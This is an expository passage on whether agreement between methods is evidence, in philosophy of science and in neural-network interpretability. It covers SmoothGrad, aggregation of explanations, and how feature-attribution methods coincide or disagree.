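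Stegenga and Menon agree with Schupbach that probabilistic independence doesn't provide the strong support people expect from robustness, but they still regard it as a good account of one kind of independent evidence. The equations measure how much support agreement provides when the error rates are known, while Schupbach's conditions help researchers decide which method to try next. His conditions are also easier to check, because a researcher only has to name a rival explanation and work out what it predicts. But researchers can't test an explanation they haven't thought of. In the Brownian example, the other explanations still have a combined probability of 0.29 after the vital force is ruled out.

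### Agreement between models

Schupbach applies the same reasoning to theoretical models. If a result still follows when a modeller replaces an unrealistic assumption, that assumption can no longer explain the result. In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) accepts Schupbach's account for some experiments but argues that it fails for a large class of models.

In Perrin's case, the molecules could cause the movement people saw. Suppose instead that several epidemiological models predict that an intervention will eradicate a disease. The hypothesis that the intervention will work in the real world can't by itself explain why the models predict success, because the prediction occurs in what Harris calls "model land". To explain the agreement, we must add that the models are adequate for this question and that this isn't luck.

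Schupbach's conditions fail when the models make incompatible assumptions, as climate models do about how clouds form. Harris considers a researcher who thinks the difference between two assumptions matters, so that at most one of the models can be adequate except by luck. The hypothesis that both are adequate then has a probability of zero and cannot explain their agreement. If the researcher instead thinks the difference is irrelevant, both models may be adequate, but they are bound to agree, so no rival hypothesis predicts that they will disagree.

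Harris illustrates the two situations with witnesses to a murder. In Room A, exactly one person saw the crime. Suppose there are four people in the room and five equally likely suspects, the witness is honest, and the others guess at random. As each person names the same suspect, the probability that the suspect is guilty rises from 20 per cent to 40, 60, 80 and then 100 per cent. The agreement is strong evidence even though it can't be explained by everyone having seen the murder. Levins's argument would work in the corresponding case, where one of the models is known to be right. In Room B, either everyone saw the crime or nobody did, and they have all agreed to give the same answer, so the answers after the first add no evidence.

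Harris concludes that agreement between models may be evidence even if no one can explain it, because a larger set of models is more likely to contain an adequate one. This depends on having sampled the plausible models well, which is hard to establish.

Harris's argument is less convincing about the common case in which a researcher doesn't know whether the difference in assumptions matters. Harris says that such a researcher is merely unsure which of the two situations applies, and so cannot use Schupbach's account either. But the researcher can give some probability to the hypothesis that both models are adequate and the difference is irrelevant, and some to the rival hypothesis that the result depends on the first model's assumption about clouds. The second model should agree under the first hypothesis but not under the rival. Schupbach's conditions then seem to hold, and learning that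 the models agree does discriminate between the hypotheses.

McLoone, Orzack and Sober raised a more general objection in 2025, which Lehtinen describes and answers. Standard probability theory assumes that a rational person already knows every truth of logic, including which results follow from which assumptions, and gives each one a probability of 1. Learning something that already had a probability of 1 can't change any other probability, so on this view robustness never confirms anything.

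Lehtinen replies that real modellers don't know in advance what follows from their assumptions. He proposes that they should become more confident that an assumption is needed for a result when they derive the result from a new combination of assumptions that includes it, and less confident when they derive the result without it. In the predator and prey example, deriving the usual result from a model in which prey can hide shows that the assumption that they can't hide was unnecessary. That makes it more likely that the result comes from the core of the model, the way each species' growth depends on the numbers of the other.

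This adds to knowledge about the model, but Lehtinen accepts that it isn't yet empirical support. For that, modellers need observations that bear on the result indirectly. Suppose climate models derive both the warming already observed and future warming from the same assumptions about carbon dioxide. Evidence for the past warming then gives some support to the forecast. Robustness helps by showing that both results depend on those assumptions and not on, say, a particular treatment of clouds. Lehtinen says this support may never be very strong.

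In his view, repeating an experiment can be informative, unlike repeating a derivation, and agreement between experiments under varied conditions gives empirical support directly. Lehtinen adds that further agreement between experiments never reduces this support. That claim is too strong when experiments share a source of error, as the third method in the calculation above shows.

Lehtinen also criticises Schupbach for requiring that H make the next result almost certain. He argues that modellers could be that confident only if they already thought the changed assumption irrelevant, and would therefore learn little from the new derivation. This is a fair warning about trivial changes, but the result has to be almost certain only on the assumption that H is true. In the Brownian example, observing the rock move is informative because the movement has a probability of 1 if H is true but only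 0.7 overall beforehand, since the vital force might be the correct explanation.

### Whether an interpretability result is more like an experiment or a derivation

A trained network is a fixed set of numbers, and the gradient at a given input or the effect of a given patch follows from them by arithmetic. Someone who already knew everything the weights imply would learn nothing by running the computation. Repeating an interpretability computation with the same inputs and settings is as uninformative as repeating a proof.

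Activation patching, though, resembles an experiment in the respects that matter most to the debate. The researcher intervenes on the network itself, so the effect is direct evidence about the network and doesn't have to be carried over from a theoretical model. Repeating the experiment on new pairs of prompts adds data, which a second derivation from the same assumptions would not. Researchers also don't know beforehand which components produce the behaviour, and Lehtinen mentions a similar ignorance as one way experimenters differ from modellers.

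Other results depend on a simplified substitute for the network, such as LIME's local model or an SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Findings about the substitute hold for the network only if the substitute is adequate, which is the extra assumption that Harris identifies. If two substitutes are both built on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions, they may agree because of it, and this is the kind of shared assumption that worries Orzack and Sober.

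Algebra guarantees some agreement between methods. For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, gradient × input gives the scores w₁x₁ and w₂x₂. Integrated gradients, measured from a reference input of zero, gives the same scores whatever the weights are. On a nonlinear network the two methods can differ, so their agreement there can be informative.

So whether agreement between interpretability methods counts as experimental evidence depends on what each method measures and assumes. A patching experiment and a probe tested on new data both produce observations of the network, but the calculation with the shared source applies to them as much as to other instruments.

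### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

Researchers rarely know how much error two methods share. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix as a way to look for shared error. Psychologists often measured a trait such as sociability with both questionnaires and ratings by acquaintances, and treated a correlation between the two as evidence that both measured the trait. But someone who likes a person may rate that person highly on everything. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommended measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and comparing all the correlations.

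Their terms, reliability and validity, correspond closely to the two meanings of robustness. They described reliability as agreement between attempts to measure one trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement when the methods are as different as possible. Both appear in the matrix, so readers can tell them apart.

To apply the idea to a language model, a researcher could score each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small in four ways. A probe on the head's output measures how well it predicts the sentiment of a text, and another probe does the same for tense. Patching the head measures its effect on a task that depends on sentiment and on one that depends on tense. The researcher then calculates how the four sets of scores correlate across the heads. These figures are invented:

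| | Sentiment, probe | Tense, probe | Sentiment, patching | Tense, patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, probe | (0.90) | | | |
| Tense, probe | 0.70 | (0.90) | | |
| Sentiment, patching | 0.35 | 0.30 | (0.85) | |
| Tense, patching | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.60 | (0.85) |

The figures in brackets show how well each measurement agrees with a repetition of itself on new texts, so all four are stable. Campbell and Fiske's criteria concern the rest of the matrix:

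- Two methods that measure the same property should correlate substantially. Here the correlation is 0.35 for both sentiment and tense, which is modest but clearly above zero for 144 heads.
- That correlation should be higher than the one between different properties measured by different methods. It is, but only just, at 0.35 against 0.30.
- It should also be higher than the correlation between different properties measured by the same method. It is much lower, at 0.35 against 0.70 for probes and 0.60 for patching.
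- The pattern of correlations between properties should be similar whichever methods are used. Testing this properly takes at least three properties.

The full matrix suggests that most of the agreement between probing and patching for sentiment is not specific to sentiment, because the sentiment probe agrees almost as well with patching for tense. Some heads may simply have larger outputs, which would make them easier to probe and more disruptive to patch. A researcher who reported only the 0.35 for sentiment could say that the two methods agree about which heads carry it. The high correlations within each method also show that a head's score depends heavily on the method.

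The matrix has limits. Every method must score the same items, so the matrix can't directly compare a heat map over words with a ranking of heads. High correlations between properties may also be genuine, if the same heads handle both. And the matrix can miss an error that affects only one property. If the positive reviews were all longer than the negative ones, probing and patching might both pick out heads that respond to length, and their correlation would look like agreement about sentiment. A researcher who suspects this can add length as a third property. If the sentiment probe's scores correlate as strongly with patching scores for length as with those for sentiment, length is a serious rival explanation for the agreement.

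## Does smoothing or averaging make explanations less faithful?

Researchers usually make explanations more stable by averaging. Smoothing averages one method's scores over many slightly altered copies of the input, and aggregation averages the scores of several methods on the same input. Averaging can make an explanation either more or less faithful. For smoothing, the effect depends largely on the size of the changes the explanation is supposed to predict.

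### SmoothGrad

The best-known smoothing method is SmoothGrad, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed for gradient maps of images. It has four steps:

1. Add random noise to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score at the noisy image.
3. Repeat this n times with fresh noise.
4. Average the n maps pixel by pixel.

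In symbols, the smoothed explanation is

E_SG(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + zᵢ),

where each zᵢ is one draw of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues found that σ worked best at 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and that the maps hardly changed beyond 50 samples.

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" suggests that the speckles in raw gradient maps may come from meaningless local fluctuations. It illustrates this with a straight path between two images that look identical. The network classified every image along the path correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel rose and fell sharply. If the speckles do come from such fluctuations, a local average should be more informative than the gradient at any one point. There were no correct maps to compare with, so the results were judged by eye on 200 images. The paper also acknowledges that the speckles might be accurate, because pixels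 scattered across the image could be central to the network's decision.

SmoothGrad has a simple mathematical interpretation. Let f_σ(x) be the average of f(x + z) over all the noise z. This is a blurred version of the model, whose output at any input is the average of the original model's outputs nearby. The slope of an average is the average of the slopes, so

∇f_σ(x) = average of ∇f(x + z).

The kinks in a ReLU network don't affect this, because a noisy input has zero probability of landing on one. SmoothGrad therefore converges to the exact gradient of the blurred model as the number of samples grows. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) builds a general theory on the same idea, combining random sampling with a standard technique for smoothing rough functions. SmoothGrad's faithfulness to the original model depends on how well the blurred model represents it.

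The noise can also push inputs outside their valid range. A black pixel with the value 0 becomes negative in half of the noisy copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range samples add their own noise to almost every SmoothGrad map, and estimates the proportion at up to 12.6 per cent.

### The fire alarm with smoothing

The fire alarm that reports the higher of two readings, f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), shows both what smoothing gains and what it costs. Suppose we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each reading at the point (1.00, 0.99). The gradient of a noisy copy is (1, 0) if the first reading is still higher and (0, 1) if it isn't. The first smoothed score is therefore the probability that the first reading stays higher. The gap between the noisy readings has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.141, so that probability is

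Φ(0.01 / 0.141) = Φ(0.071) ≈ 0.53,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The smoothed explanation is (0.53, 0.47), compared with (1, 0) before smoothing.

At (0.99, 1.00), the smoothed explanation is (0.47, 0.53). Between the two points, each score changes by about 0.056 and each reading by 0.01, so the smoothed explanation changes 5.6 times as much as the input, compared with 100 times for the raw gradient. Doubling the noise would halve the smoothed explanation's ratio.

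These figures assume unlimited samples. With 50 samples, the first score has a standard error of about 0.07, larger than the 0.056 difference between the two points. Unless the experimenter reuses the same noise, two runs on the same point could then differ more than the two points do, much as two runs of LIME can differ on the same input.

The smoothed scores are the exact gradient of a different alarm. At (1.00, 0.99), the blurred alarm gives an output of about 1.05, because the higher of two noisy readings tends to be one that the noise has raised. For the real alarm, the raw and smoothed gradients make these predictions:

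| Change to one reading | Actual change in output | Raw gradient predicts | Smoothed gradient predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise x₁ by 0.005 | +0.005 | +0.005 | +0.0026 |
| Raise x₂ by 0.005 | 0 | 0 | +0.0024 |
| Raise x₁ by 0.1 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.053 |
| Raise x₂ by 0.1 | +0.09 | 0 | +0.047 |
| Lower x₁ by 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.053 |
| Lower x₂ by 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.047 |

For changes of 0.005, the raw gradient is exact and smoothing only introduces errors. For changes of 0.1, the raw gradient is exactly right twice and badly wrong twice, while the smoothed gradient is moderately wrong every time. Infidelity squares the errors, so the two large ones count heavily. Smoothing lowers the average infidelity over the four changes of 0.1 from 0.0041 to 0.0020. No other pair of scores would do noticeably better, since the best possible pair is (0.55, 0.45). The two explanations have equal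 infidelity when the changes are about 0.019. Smoothing makes this explanation less faithful for smaller changes and more faithful for larger ones.

Too much noise makes explanations less faithful at other points. At (1.00, 0.70), the second sensor has no effect on the output for any change of 0.1, so the raw gradient (1, 0) is exact. Noise of 0.1 gives (0.98, 0.02), which is nearly right. Noise of 1 gives (0.58, 0.42), which wrongly makes the second sensor look almost as important as the first. With still more noise, the scores approach the same value, (0.5, 0.5), at every point.

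### When smoothing improves both measures

Yeh and colleagues proved two theorems about smoothing. The first shows that a smoothed explanation's maximum sensitivity is no greater than the average of the original explanation's maximum sensitivity over the surrounding points. The theorem requires no assumptions about the model, but it doesn't guarantee that smoothing reduces sensitivity at every point. Near (1.00, 0.80), the alarm's raw gradient is (1, 0) and stays the same when the readings change slightly. The smoothed scores, about (0.92, 0.08), do change slightly, because smoothing replaces an abrupt jump with a gradual change over a wider area.

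The second theorem measures faithfulness by infidelity and has conditions. It gives the bound

infidelity of the smoothed explanation at x ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the original explanation around x.

- C₁ compares two quantities: how much the model's response to a change varies between neighbouring points, and how badly the neighbours' explanations predict the response at x. It is small when the explanation is much more erratic than the model.
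- C₂ is never more than 1, and it is small when the neighbours' errors have different signs and cancel out.

Smoothing is guaranteed to improve on that average if C₂ is less than 1 − 2√C₁. If C₁ is 0.04, for example, C₂ must be below 0.6. Yeh and colleagues state the condition as C₁ ≤ 1/√2, or about 0.71, but the bound is useful only if C₁ is below 0.25, because otherwise the denominator is not positive.

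The alarm does not meet this stricter condition. For the four changes of 0.1, C₁ is at least 0.6, because the alarm's response varies a lot within the range of the noise. Smoothing still halves the infidelity at (1.00, 0.99), so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

Yeh and colleagues also give an example in which smoothing works at every point. They define a function of two features, a and b, whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow stripes. At a = 20 and b = 11.9 the gradient is (1, 0), so b appears irrelevant. But raising b to 15.9 increases the output from 16 to 18, because the change crosses several stripes. Averaging over a large area gives scores close to (0.5, 0.5), which predict an increase of 4 × 0.5 = 2, matching the actual increase. The alarm, by contrast, has only two regions, so averaging over a large area mixes in distant behaviour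 that is irrelevant to the input.

In their experiments, Yeh and colleagues smoothed three explanation methods and measured the results on 50 images per dataset. These are some of the scores before and after smoothing, and lower is better:

| Method and dataset | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Infidelity before | Infidelity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, handwritten digits | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
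| Integrated gradients, handwritten digits | 0.47 | 0.26 | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| Gradient, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| Integrated gradients, CIFAR-10 | 1.08 | 0.90 | 16.03 | 15.90 |
| Gradient, ImageNet | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Guided backpropagation, ImageNet | 1.09 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The paper describes smoothing as reducing both sensitivity and infidelity for every method and dataset. That is slightly too strong, since two of the figures did not change, but none got worse. On ImageNet, smoothing roughly halved the gradient's sensitivity but reduced its infidelity by only 4 per cent. In the study where participants had to say whether a model used the picture or the caption, smoothing the gradient lowered its infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but participants' accuracy rose only from 47 to 50 per cent, which is what guessing would give.

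These results all used moderate smoothing. When Yeh and colleagues increased the radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on the digits, sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first, then gradually rose. The alarm follows the same pattern if we consider points both near and far from where its readings are equal.

### The argument that stability has a price

Tan and Tian's *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* (2023) seems to contradict this. They prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's robustness, so a robust model already gives robust explanations. Combining a non-robust model with a smoothing kernel makes its explanations strictly more robust, but they argue that it may also make them less faithful. They say this argument holds for any model, prove the trade-off for SmoothGrad, and support it with experiments on six explanation methods and four network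 architectures.

The two results are compatible, because Tan and Tian claim that greater robustness *may* reduce faithfulness, and Yeh and colleagues claim that under certain conditions it need not. The alarm is an example of both, since the same smoothed explanation at the same point is less faithful for changes of 0.005 and more faithful for changes of 0.1. The review *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that averaging explanations over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness, but cites Yeh and colleagues as evidence that averaging can also increase it.

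Other evidence for a trade-off relies on a different meaning of faithfulness. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, define fidelity error as the distance between the smoothed map and the unsmoothed one. Under this definition, the raw gradient is perfectly faithful, and any smoothing that changes it reduces faithfulness. At (1.00, 0.99), the distance between the smoothed map (0.53, 0.47) and the raw gradient (1, 0) is 0.67, so smoothing appears to make the explanation much less faithful, even though it halves the infidelity for changes of 0.1. The definition makes sense only if the user wants to know the raw gradient.

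Ye and Farnia also study a different kind of stability, which is how much a map changes when the network is trained on different data. They prove upper bounds on this instability and on the fidelity error. As σ grows, the instability bound shrinks and the fidelity error bound grows in proportion to σ. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the fidelity error itself also increased consistently with σ, which the upper bound alone does not prove.

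One experiment compared gradient maps from two copies of a network, each trained on a separate set of 500,000 ImageNet photographs. Smoothing doubled the overlap between the maps' 500 highest-scoring pixels from 0.061 to 0.122, measured as the number of pixels in both top-500 sets divided by the number in either. Most of the top pixels still differed, as the maps shared roughly 57 of the 500 before smoothing and 109 after.

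Ye and Farnia's practical advice is more useful than their definition of fidelity. A developer who wants to know why a network misclassified one image needs a map that reflects that particular network, including its peculiarities. A doctor who uses a network to learn which parts of the eye show signs of anaemia wants a pattern that would reappear after retraining. The doctor therefore has more reason to accept smoothing, though a pattern that reappears could still come from a bias in the data.

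Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, give a reason to take the speckles seriously. They argue that ReLU networks really do respond to very fine detail, sometimes to individual pixels, so a speckled map can reflect how the network works. To measure this, they treat a gradient map as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and define its expected frequency as

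EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω,

where ω is the fineness of a pattern and S(ω) is its strength in the map. SmoothGrad lowers this number by explaining a smoother surrogate. They call the resulting difference between the surrogate's expected frequency and the original network's the explanation gap.

A large gap shows that smoothing has removed fine detail from the explanation. A small gap is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because two maps can have equally fine patterns in completely different places. The gap also doesn't show whether the lost detail matters. Someone who wants to predict the effect of blanking out a whole patch of an image may not need that detail.

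### Smoothing the model

Researchers can avoid the explanation gap by smoothing the network itself and using the smoothed network, so that the explanation describes the model that makes the decisions. Mehrpanah and colleagues replace each ReLU with a version blurred by a normal distribution and train the network with it from the start. On all the image datasets they tested, more blurring gave gradient maps with a lower expected frequency, without any averaging afterwards.

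Training a network to resist small adversarial changes has a similar effect. On the handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues found that the gradient's sensitivity fell from 2.32 in an ordinary network to 0.21 in one trained this way, and its infidelity fell from 2.42 to 0.36. Smoothing the second network's explanations reduced their infidelity only to 0.35. This fits Tan and Tian's claim that robust models automatically have robust explanations. Some of the drop in infidelity may occur because a network whose output changes less leaves less room for large errors in predicting those changes.

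Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, smooth the model to prove that its explanations are stable. Their explanations mark each feature as important or not, and their notion of stability differs from the ones above. Suppose a classifier identifies a dog in a photograph with all but the marked patches blanked out. The explanation is stable if restoring any combination of the other patches leaves that classification unchanged. A relaxed version requires this only for up to r restored patches.

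Multiplicative smoothing multiplies the input by random zeros and ones, so that each patch survives with probability λ, and averages the classifier's scores over many such masks. A short argument shows why this produces a guarantee:

- Restoring one patch makes a difference only under the masks that keep it, which are a fraction λ of the total.
- Each class score lies between 0 and 1, so one patch can change the averaged score by at most λ, and r patches by at most rλ.
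- In the worst case, the leading class loses rλ and the runner-up gains rλ. The prediction is therefore safe as long as 2rλ is less than the gap between them.

With λ = 0.2 and a gap of 0.9, the guarantee covers two restored patches, since 2 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.8 is below 0.9 and 2 × 3 × 0.2 = 1.2 is above it. The gap can never exceed 1, so a guarantee for ten patches requires λ below 0.05. The classifier would then have to recognise the dog with more than 95 per cent of the visible patches blanked out each time. Strong guarantees therefore tend to reduce the accuracy of both the classifier's predictions and their explanations.

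In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier certificates for relying on heavily smoothed classifiers and often still being too conservative. They propose soft stability, the probability that the prediction stays the same after restoring a random selection of hidden patches. Anyone can estimate this by trying random selections, without knowing how the classifier works or smoothing it first. By a standard statistical bound, 738 trials are enough to estimate the probability to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. Smoothing can still raise the probability, and Jin and colleagues report that mild smoothing balances accuracy and stability better than the heavy smoothing earlier certificates needed.

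The probabilistic guarantee is weaker. Suppose an explanation marks 10 of 64 patches and has a 95 per cent probability of surviving the restoration of four others. There are 316,251 ways to choose those four patches, so about 15,800 of them would change the prediction, and an adversary could look for one. The probability is more informative for someone concerned about ordinary variation than for someone concerned about an adversary.

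Neither guarantee shows that an explanation is faithful. An explanation that marks every patch is perfectly stable in this sense, because no patches are left to restore, but it gives no more information about the model than a constant heat map does.

### Combining several methods

Aggregation combines the scores of different methods into a weighted average,

ē = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_k e_k,

where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. The combination can change no more between two inputs than its components do on average, so it is often more stable than a typical component. It may also be harder to manipulate, since an attacker has to change several maps at once.

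There is a similar result for accuracy. Suppose t is the correct set of scores, and the k methods have equal weights. Then

‖ē − t‖² = average of ‖eᵢ − t‖² − average of ‖eᵢ − ē‖².

The left side is the error of the combined explanation. The first term on the right is the average error of the individual methods, and the second is their disagreement, measured as how far they are from their own average. The combined error is therefore never larger than the average error, and is smaller by exactly the amount of disagreement, but it can still be larger than the error of the best method.

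*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) chooses weights for combining feature attribution methods by optimising measures of robustness and faithfulness, and reports that the results consistently beat individual methods and earlier ways of combining them. On whatever measure the weights optimise, the best combination must be at least as good as the best single method, because all the weight can go to that method. A more demanding test would use a measure that played no part in choosing the weights. The choice of measure also matters, because weights that optimised stability alone would favour a constant explanation if one were available.

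Averaging two correct explanations can also produce a wrong one if they measure different things. At (1.00, 0.99), the alarm's exact scores are (1, 0) for slight changes in a reading and (0.01, 0) for losing a sensor, which average to (0.505, 0). Based on that average, lowering x₁ by 0.005 should lower the output by about 0.0025, but the output actually falls by 0.005. Losing the first sensor should lower the output by 0.505, but it actually falls by 0.01.

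### Why an average of methods is not triangulation

Aggregation and triangulation both use several methods, but a combined heat map doesn't show whether the methods agreed. Suppose three methods give one feature scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and another feature scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Both features average 0.5, so a researcher who sees only the averages can't tell that the methods agree about the first feature and conflict about the second.

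A researcher using triangulation would ask whether the methods could have made the same mistake about the first feature. For the second, she would investigate why the methods disagree, which Wimsatt considered one of the main benefits of comparing instruments. Averaging removes the evidence of disagreement that would prompt her to investigate.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that the methods share, either. If every method's score contains a common error b and an independent error with standard deviation τ, the expected squared error of an average of k methods is

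b² + τ²/k.

With b = 0.2 and τ = 0.3, a single method has an expected squared error of 0.13. Averaging three methods reduces it to 0.07 and averaging nine reduces it to 0.05, but adding more methods cannot bring it below 0.04. The remaining error is harder to notice because the combined map looks cleaner. For example, the average of gradient × input and integrated gradients can still show the outline that both methods get from multiplying by the input.

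Researchers can keep some of the information that averaging loses by also reporting the spread of the scores. For smoothing, Gan, Mao and colleagues (2022) compute a confidence interval for each feature's score alongside the smoothed map, and test whether the feature is significantly important or unimportant. A wide interval indicates that the smoothed score averages over a lot of variation. Researchers could also report the spread across methods, which would distinguish the feature with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 from the one with scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. But a narrow spread across methods is reassuring only to the extent that the methods are independent.

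## Are feature-attribution methods independent of one another?

Many feature-attribution methods are closely related mathematically, even though they look very different, and on some models they are bound to agree whatever the model has learned. A researcher who gets similar scores from several of them may therefore have less independent evidence than she thinks.

### A model on which the methods must agree

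Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a linear model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂.

Suppose she puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, so C is $115,000. With a baseline of zero, meaning that nothing invested is the point of comparison, three methods score the investments as follows:

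- Gradient × input multiplies each coefficient by the amount invested, which gives 1.05 × 100,000 = 105,000 and 10 × 1,000 = 10,000.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from (0, 0) to (100,000, 1,000) and multiplies the average by the input. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the average is (1.05, 10) and the scores are again 105,000 and 10,000.
- Occlusion sets one investment to zero at a time and records the fall in output. Without the first investment, C falls by 105,000. Without the second, it falls by 10,000.

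On any linear model, all three methods reduce to wᵢxᵢ, the weight times the input. A researcher who has run one of them can therefore calculate the results of the other two. Those results will agree with the first whether or not the claim she is testing is true, so their agreement isn't evidence for or against it. Running the other two methods could reveal a programming error, but she would learn nothing more about the model.

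The three methods also share any mistake in the choice of baseline. If the investor had to keep at least $95,000 in the first investment, the sensible baseline is (95,000, 0). The scores are then 1.05 × 5,000 = 5,250 and 10,000, which reverses the order. With a zero baseline, all three methods would rank the wrong investment as more important. They also give a score of zero to any feature whose value is zero, so if black pixels have the value 0, none of them can show that a network recognises a handwritten 0 by its empty centre.

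### Gradient methods that coincide

Ancona and colleagues also studied two methods that pass scores backwards through a network: DeepLIFT and ε-LRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that divides each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. They proved that both methods amount to multiplying the input, or its difference from the baseline, by a modified gradient. The modification is in the slope that each method uses for a non-linear unit g with input z:

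- Gradient × input uses the ordinary slope, g′(z).
- ε-LRP uses g(z)/z.
- DeepLIFT uses (g(z) − g(z₀))/(z − z₀), where z₀ is the unit's input on the baseline.

For a ReLU, g(z)/z equals the slope, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative. On a ReLU network, ε-LRP and gradient × input therefore give identical scores. If the network also has no biases (constants added to a unit's input), then with a zero baseline, z₀ is 0 for every unit and DeepLIFT gives the same scores. Integrated gradients also gives these scores from a zero baseline, because scaling the whole input up from zero never switches a ReLU on or off, so the gradient stays the same along the path. All four methods therefore agree on such a network despite their different derivations, even if the network is far from linear.

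Most real networks have biases, so this agreement is only approximate. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximated integrated gradients well. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods they tested, including occlusion, gave equivalent scores. They took this as a sign that the network was behaving almost linearly, with each word contributing regardless of its context. Agreement can therefore be evidence that a network behaves almost linearly, which is a different claim from one about which words matter.

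### Removing features and approximating models

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 methods, including LIME, SHAP and occlusion, all work by removing features and observing the effect. Three choices fix each method:

- how it removes a feature, for example by setting it to zero or by replacing it with values drawn from the data
- which behaviour of the model it examines, such as a single prediction or the error over a whole dataset
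- how it summarises the effects of removing many different combinations of features.

Occlusion summarises by removing one feature at a time. SHAP uses the Shapley value, which adds the features one by one in every possible order and averages each one's contribution. Covert and colleagues could combine these choices freely, which let them build more than 60 new methods. According to a shorter version of the work, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), many researchers arrived at the same principle "with some degree of independence". But methods invented independently can still have the same weakness.

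One such weakness is that an input with features removed may resemble nothing in the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes how Slack and colleagues exploited this to train a model that discriminates when given real people's data but not when given the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create. Both methods then wrongly suggest that the model is fair, and they do so for the same reason.

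*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) connects removal methods to gradient methods by showing that eight methods all fit a linear model to the original model near a given input. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and in whether the linear model must match the original model's outputs or its gradients.

| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model matches |
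|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly small random noise added | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added | Slopes |
| C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise) | Random noise added | Outputs |
| Gradient × input | Whole input multiplied by a number just below 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Whole input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Random sets of features removed, weighted by closeness to the input | Outputs |
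| KernelSHAP (a way of estimating SHAP scores) | Random sets of features removed, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature singled out at a time | Outputs |

Han and colleagues cite a proof that C-LIME and SmoothGrad converge to the same explanation, even though C-LIME only queries the model and SmoothGrad needs its gradients. They converge because, with normally distributed noise, the slope of the best-fitting linear model equals the average slope of the original model.

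Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If a model isn't linear, any linear explanation that fits it well in one neighbourhood fits badly in some other neighbourhood. Its worst error there is at least as large as the model's distance from the nearest linear model. We should therefore expect methods that use different neighbourhoods to disagree on complex models, even when each fits its own neighbourhood as well as possible. The framework does not cover DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation, so it can't explain every disagreement.

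### Measuring disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they often found the methods disagreed. All but one thought the scores were not comparable across methods. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome.

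Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two methods explain why a model refused a loan. One gives debts 0.5, income −0.3, employment 0.2 and age 0.1. The other gives debts 0.4, employment −0.3, income −0.2 and age 0.1. If we rank features by the size of their scores and look at the top three, the measures are:

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top threes | 3/3 |
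| Rank agreement | Those also in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Those with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Those with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two full rankings | 0.80 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 5/6 |

The same two explanations can thus look identical or mostly different, depending on the measure. Some agreement is also expected by chance. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features on one of their datasets, COMPAS, which describes criminal defendants with seven features. Two random rankings would share 5/7 of their top five on average, so a feature agreement of 0.71 would be no better than chance.

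"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compares six methods on models trained on two tabular datasets, news articles and photographs. On COMPAS, a tabular dataset of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. On the news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10 per cent of their top 11 words in the same position. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain these results, because the methods were run with enough samples that taking more would barely have changed the scores.

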